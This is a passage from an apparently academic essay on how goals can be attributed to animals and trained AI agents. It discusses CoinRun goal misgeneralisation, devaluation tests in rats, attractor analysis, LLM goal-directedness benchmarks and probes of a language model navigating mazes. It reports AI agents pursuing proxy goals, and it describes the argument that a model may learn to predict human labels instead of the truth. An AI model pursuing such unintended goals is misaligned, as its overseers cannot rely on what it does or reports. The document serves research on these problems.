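On the constraint view, any purpose the agent has, like that of other trained networks, comes from its designers, who wanted it to get the coin. The agent heads to the right from the start and gets round obstacles, so it meets the first two of Barandiaran and Rama's conditions for goal-directed behaviour. The third condition is that what it does next must depend on whether it has succeeded. The agent does badly on this one, because it keeps running after it reaches the end. It had no chance to learn anything else in training, since every episode ended when it reached the coin.

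On the attribution view, the agent wants to go right, because that description best predicts its behaviour. "It wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the wall" predicted its behaviour just as well on the training levels, but less well in the tests. A defender of the view can say that the agent wanted to go right all along, since the three descriptions already made different predictions about levels nobody had built.

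Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of misgeneralisation is close to this view. It compares how probable a system's path would be for an agent with some goal and for a "device" that has a fixed response to whatever is in front of it. They tested this on artificial paths in a simulated grid. A path that went efficiently to the target's former location had a probability of more than 99.9 per cent of coming from an agent, while one that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point had a probability of about 7 per cent. The definition also requires the system to earn low reward, but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, it doesn't specify how low.

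On all of these positions, the best description of the agent's behaviour is that it is moving to the right. They disagree mainly about whether missing the coin counts as a failure. Calling it one requires an appeal to the agent's training or to what its designers wanted.

### Later experiments

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The percentage needed varies between games. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze games in which a simulated mouse could learn the wrong goal. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and the mouse could learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. With ordinary training, the wrong goal persisted in two games until about 10 per cent of levels required different behaviour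 for the right and wrong goals. In the third game, 1 per cent was enough.

This happens because rare failures barely reduce the total reward. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of levels, a mouse that fails on all of them can still get 99 per cent of the possible reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also tried choosing training levels by regret, which is how far the mouse's reward falls short of the best possible in that level. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the training program shows it more of those levels. The most advanced version learned the right goal in all three games, even when only one in 100,000 of the original levels distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. However, this version had to be given the best possible reward for each level. In the most complex game, a version that estimated it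 did worse than ordinary training.

In these experiments, both methods rewarded the same thing and differed only in the choice of levels. So we can't predict what a system will pursue just from knowing what it was rewarded for. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly argues that a system that learns from people's labels may learn to predict what a person would say instead of what is true, even if every label is correct, because both policies do equally well in training.

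Brown and Young studied what happens when agents learn one goal after another. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on only one goal, and the other 96 went on to train on a second. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. Training had not taught the agents to choose between objects, but their choices were largely predictable. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, similar to a chess player's rating. In about 90 per cent of the pairs they had held back from the scoring, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

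After the second stage, agents also still valued features of the object they had pursued in the first, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and the new feature less. An agent's latest training objective therefore does not fully predict what it pursues. These results come from one type of network in simple mazes, with one training run for each sequence of goals.

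The details may not apply to other systems. Brown and Young's agents generally relied more on shape than on colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem, the same colour as its original target, 89 per cent of the time. Both teams used networks of the same broad type, so researchers cannot yet infer a system's goals from its general design.

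### Equally fit, differently wired

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, describes a case that separates selection from organisation. Animats are simulated creatures whose small networks evolve through random mutation and selection among competitors. Blocks fell one at a time, and each animat had to catch those of size 1 and avoid those of size 3. Each network had at most two sensors, two motors and four elements in between.

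The researchers ran 50 separate populations for 60,000 generations, and 13 of them produced animats that never made a mistake. In six of these, the network had feedback connections, so some elements could affect each other. In the other seven, signals travelled only from the sensors to the motors.

On the selected-effect view, the two types have the same purpose, since selection favoured both for catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. The attribution view gives the same result, because anyone who assumes that this is what they want will predict perfectly which blocks they catch. Albantakis argues that a system can have goals that matter to the system itself only if it is a single thing in its own right, which means that every part must both affect and be affected by the rest. Integrated information, written Φ, tests for this. It is zero for any one-way network, because at least one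 part is unaffected by the others. In one of the animats with feedback, Albantakis finds a core of two elements for which Φ is above zero.

Albantakis treats integration as necessary but not sufficient for having goals, and does not claim that these two elements, which have far too little structure, have any. Integration also differs from closure of constraints, because the elements affect one another without keeping one another in existence. By the integration requirement, the CoinRun agent would have no goals of its own, since its network is also one-way.

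It is not obvious why a system would need feedback to have goals. Albantakis accepts that a large enough one-way network could perform any task, so two systems could do the same things while only one of them was a candidate for having goals. Evolution might favour feedback because integrated networks do the same work with fewer parts, and the animats did evolve more integrated networks when the task became harder and needed more memory. But this doesn't explain why a goal would require feedback. The animats' connections are also only simulated, and the computer's physical circuits are the same whichever animat it is running. If physical organisation is what matters, the two animats may not differ.

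## Tests for goals in animals and trained systems

Two animats with different wiring can catch the same blocks, and two rats can press the same lever equally often for different reasons. One rat may press because it wants the food that pressing brings, while the other may press out of habit, triggered by the sight of the lever. Psychologists tell the two apart by spoiling the food and checking whether the rat presses less.

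### Outcome devaluation in rats

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran the test in three steps:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received another type that came whether or not they pressed.
2. The experimenters gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods by pairing it with illness. For some rats this was the food they had pressed for, and for the rest it was the free food.
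3. The rats then had access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

Rats pressed less than the others if they had an aversion to the food they had pressed for. Illness alone can't explain this, because every rat had acquired an aversion to something, and a later check found that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The final step has to take place without food. If pressing still delivered the spoiled food, the rats might press less simply because the unpleasant result had weakened a habit. Without food, a rat can rely only on two things it learned separately: that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. A drop in pressing suggests that it has combined them.

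The goal can be as specific as a particular flavour of food. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. After brief training, they pressed less if they had just filled up on that flavour than if they had filled up on another.

Okasha points out that researchers who study animal behaviour use "goal-directed" in a narrower sense than Nagel did, for behaviour that results from a mental representation of the goal. The devaluation test is used to detect goals in this sense. In *Hierarchical Action Control*, Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) add that a goal-directed action should also change when it no longer causes the outcome.

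On the selected-effect view, by contrast, getting food is the purpose of the rats' pressing, as with Papineau's pigeon, even in a rat that would now refuse to eat it. The test measures whether the outcome still controls the behaviour, which the rat's history does not show.

A rat can also fail the test because its likes and dislikes are out of date. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever for sugar water, or to do the reverse. They made half the rats ill immediately after a session and the rest six hours later, which was too late to put them off the sugar water. In a test without sugar water the next day, the rats made ill immediately performed the second action less than the other group did, but performed the first just as often.

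In a second experiment, all the rats fell ill immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar water again before the test. Tasting it again reduced the earlier action but didn't affect the later one. An experimenter who had measured only the earlier action in the first experiment would have concluded that the rats weren't working for sugar water.

### What extended training changes

In many experiments, moderately trained rats press a lever less often after the food it delivers is devalued, while rats with much more training press about as often as before. The usual explanation is that each rewarded press strengthens a direct link between the situation and the movement, until that link controls the pressing regardless of how much the rat values the food.

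In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), for example, rats with an aversion to their sugar pellets pressed as much as other rats when pressing delivered no pellets, but pressed less once it delivered them again. They evidently disliked the pellets, but this didn't affect their pressing until the pellets arrived.

Balleine and Dezfouli warn that failing the test doesn't prove that an action is a habit. The animal may be confused, forgetful, or unable to connect what it knows with what it wants. Experiments with people give strong reason to take this warning seriously. In one well-known study, people who had trained for three days kept pressing a key for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who had trained for one day pressed less. Three later studies failed to reproduce the difference.

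Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of the apparent habits in these studies were really goal-directed, because someone who is full may keep pressing to earn food for later. They replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost money. Among 107 participants, the length of training made no difference, and most people stopped pressing for the outcome that now cost them. The devaluation tended to have worked less well on those who kept pressing, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) also found no sign of habits after three days of training, using a test that changed whether pressing helped to produce the reward.

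The rat results may still be correct, but the human studies show that a devaluation test depends on the experimenter's guess about the goal. A person who wants snacks for tomorrow will seem to be acting out of habit if the experimenter assumes the goal is to eat them now.

### Devaluing a program's reward

Psychologists often liken habits to model-free reinforcement learning, which stores an estimate of how good each action is. They liken goal-directed action to model-based learning, which uses a model of what each action leads to. Q-learning is model-free, so the simulated mouse trained with it to open a door and reach cheese should behave like a rat with a habit.

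After long training, the mouse's estimates settle at 10 for eating the cheese and 9 for opening the door. Suppose we poison the cheese, so that eating it is worth −10, and let the mouse discover this somewhere away from the door. Its estimate for eating falls to −10, but its estimate for opening the door stays at 9, because Q-learning revises an estimate only after the mouse performs that action. Back at the door, the mouse opens it and then leaves the cheese alone. A model-based mouse would work out that the door no longer led to anything worth having, and would have no reason to open it.

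Real rats differ from the Q-learning mouse. Tasting the sugar water again was enough to make them perform the earlier of their two actions less, although they had not performed that action since. This suggests that the rats used some knowledge of what the action led to.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) describes a full simulation of the rat experiment. A learning agent earns a reward of 1 by pressing a lever and then going to the food tray, until poison changes the reward to −1. A test like this can give a different answer from Butlin's account of agency. Butlin would say that the Q-learning mouse has goals because rewards over whole episodes shaped what it does, but by the psychologists' standard, the mouse opens the door out of habit.

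### The attractors of a trained policy

The attractor view suggests a different test. If a trained agent always makes the same move in the same situation, a computer can follow it from every starting point and list where it ends up. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, did this with small networks that had learned to walk to a requested square on a grid. Each network received a reward of 1 for reaching the square and nothing otherwise. Dash trained 20 networks in each of five settings, including a larger grid and one with walls.

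The method is simple:

1. Choose a requested square and switch off the random moves that the agent made during training.
2. For every square on the grid, record which square the agent moves to next.
3. Follow these moves from each starting square. The grid is finite, so every path eventually returns to a square it has already visited, and it then repeats forever.
4. Sort the endings. The agent may reach the requested square, get stuck on another square (a false fixed point), or go round and round in a cycle.
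5. Count the squares in the basin of each ending.

Dash's figures imply that about 56 per cent of starting squares on the main grid of 64 squares led to a false fixed point or a cycle. The average over all 7,760 combinations of network and requested square was about 71 per cent. The requested square attracted at least three quarters of the grid in only 17 per cent of these combinations.

One network could do very well with one request and fail completely with another. It reached the square (3, 4) from every starting point, but when the request was (4, 3), which is diagonally adjacent, most starting points led to a cycle elsewhere. It never reached (7, 3), because it didn't step into it from any neighbouring square.

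Dash found that failing this local check is a good warning sign. On the main grid, if the agent stepped into the requested square from at most half of the neighbouring squares, it usually reached that square from less than a quarter of the grid. This rule identified 93 per cent of such failures, and 92 per cent of its warnings were correct. Passing the check doesn't guarantee success, since an agent may step in from every neighbouring square and still get trapped further away.

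#### Are the false attractors goals?

A false fixed point has the properties of a goal on the attractor view. The agent reaches it from many squares and returns to it after being moved elsewhere in the basin. If every attractor is a goal, a network that receives the request (7, 3) has several goals, and none of them is the square it was trained to reach.

An attractor theorist could accept this, since the CoinRun agent also seemed to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. But running right had led the CoinRun agent to its coins, whereas Dash's networks were never rewarded for getting stuck in the wrong place. On the selected-effect view, these networks are failing to reach the requested square, which is the more natural conclusion.

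The method also makes the requested square an attractor by definition, because it assumes the agent stays there after arriving. The square (7, 3) is therefore an attractor even though no other square leads to it. An attractor theorist needs at least to say how large a basin must be before its attractor counts as a goal.

The existence of these cases matters more than the exact percentages. The networks had only 500 practice runs, and on the main grid they reached the requested square less than half the time. Some of the traps might also disappear if the agent occasionally moved at random, as it did in training.

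### Separating willingness from ability

An agent may fail to reach its goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. The maximum-entropy measure does not distinguish these two cases. A mouse that finds the cheese three times in four gets a low score even if it is doing its best with a poor sense of smell.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a measure that adjusts for ability:

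goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

Suppose the mouse scores +1 for finding the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse that moves at random averages 0, and this one averages 0.5. If its sense of smell is too weak for it to do better, its goal-directedness is 0.5 / 0.5, or 1. If it could have found the cheese by smell every time, its goal-directedness is 0.5 / 1, or 0.5.

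Everitt and colleagues applied this to language models by giving them simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. Averaging four readings halves the typical error, so a model whose goal was to build the tallest tower had good reason to keep measuring.

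The researchers estimated each model's ability by testing it on measuring alone and recording its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the larger task and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, or build those towers despite distractions and moves that sometimes went wrong.

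Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Both had very high goal-directedness scores on the task of building two similar towers because they did about as well as their abilities allowed, though no model built the towers perfectly. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it", but its results were still well below what it could have achieved.

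All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current ones. The more lasting result is that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, as we would expect if the scores measured a stable trait.

The test measures how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt, but it can't show what else the model might be pursuing. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with careful measuring. A model with a low score might therefore be only weakly directed at building the tower but strongly directed at finishing quickly. The researchers also assume that a model uses its full ability on small tasks. If it doesn't, they will underestimate its ability and its goal-directedness score will be too high.

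### What behaviour alone can reveal

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that there are limits to what observing a system's behaviour can reveal about its goals, even for an idealised system. They start from Dennett's intentional stance. Their system always chooses whatever it believes will best achieve its objective, and its beliefs about the effects of its actions in training are exactly right.

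One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In training, the patients did as follows:

| Patients | Healthy after A | Healthy after B |
|---|---|---|
| Good blood pressure (two in five) | Half | All |
| Other patients (three in five) | A third | A third |

Now suppose that doctors add a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Treatment B worked for every patient who already had good blood pressure, which suggests choosing B, but the other patients might respond differently when a drug changes their blood pressure. The AI might believe that 80 per cent of all patients would then be healthy after B and 20 per cent after A, or that 40 per cent would be healthy after B and 80 per cent after A. Both sets of beliefs fit the training results perfectly, so nobody can tell from those results which treatment the AI will choose.

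Observation is sometimes enough to rule out a choice. If nine in ten patients had good blood pressure to begin with, and they responded to each treatment as in the table, at least 90 per cent would be healthy after B with the new drug. At most 55 per cent would be healthy after A, even if A worked for all the remaining patients, so the AI would choose B whichever beliefs it had. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for ruling out a choice in this way, and it is easier to meet when the new circumstances were common in training. They also prove that if the AI knows something has changed but the change is left completely unspecified, observers can't rule out any choice.

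These results assume that the observer knows the AI's objective. If the AI might have learned a substitute objective, and the observer knows nothing about how it relates to the intended one, the AI's behaviour in training again rules out nothing. CoinRun posed this problem until someone moved the coin. An observer who knows that the two objectives usually agree can again make some predictions, though less precise ones.

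None of this refutes the attribution view. Two AIs with different beliefs about the drug would behave differently once doctors prescribed it, so there is still a fact about which attribution predicts better, even though the observer hasn't yet seen the behaviour that would reveal it. Bellot and colleagues show that evidence from several environments narrows the possibilities. This helps explain why outcome devaluation is so useful, since watching rats press for food they still wanted would never have separated goals from habits.

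### A language model in a maze

Researchers can also get round these limits by looking inside the system. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined this approach with behavioural tests to study GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a complete text map of a grid and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares across and ranged from open spaces to mazes.

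The model made the best move every time in open grids, but only about two thirds of the time in full mazes. Arghal and colleagues then rotated or reflected the grids, flipped them along a diagonal, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. The tests could have missed a small effect, but the model clearly wasn't just favouring one side, as the CoinRun agent favoured the right.

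The researchers also put a key in some grids. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75 per cent went towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs.

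Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. This is plausible, but they did not test it. If they are right, the key is like a snack that a person keeps earning after they have stopped wanting it, because both were worth getting in other circumstances.

#### Reading the model's map

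To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes, which are small networks that read information from another network's internal activity. A probe classified each square as holding the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The best probe was right about 70 to 75 per cent of the time, but it was poor at locating walls. It often marked several squares near the goal as the goal, though its top prediction was less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids.

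This rough map may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the probe's map had been accurate. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map, much as the tern flies to a site when it has no evidence that the site has gone.

The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. A wrong move will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by luck, particularly in an open grid, where two of the four possible moves are often equally good. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the probe's map in nearly all conditions. The fit to the map improved when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

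The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, and the activity changed as it did so. After the reasoning, the probe's accuracy on the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, but another probe's accuracy in identifying the next move rose from 42 to 66 per cent. Guessing the next move would be right 25 per cent of the time. Longer plans were harder to read. The best result for five moves in a row was 7 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

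Arghal and colleagues also replaced the model's activity with activity from altered grids in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its move. Changing a single layer at the markers around the end of the prompt, where the probes had found the map, had no effect. On the teleosemantic account, the activity at those markers represents the goal's position only if some other part of the network uses it to choose moves, and the study did not find such a part.
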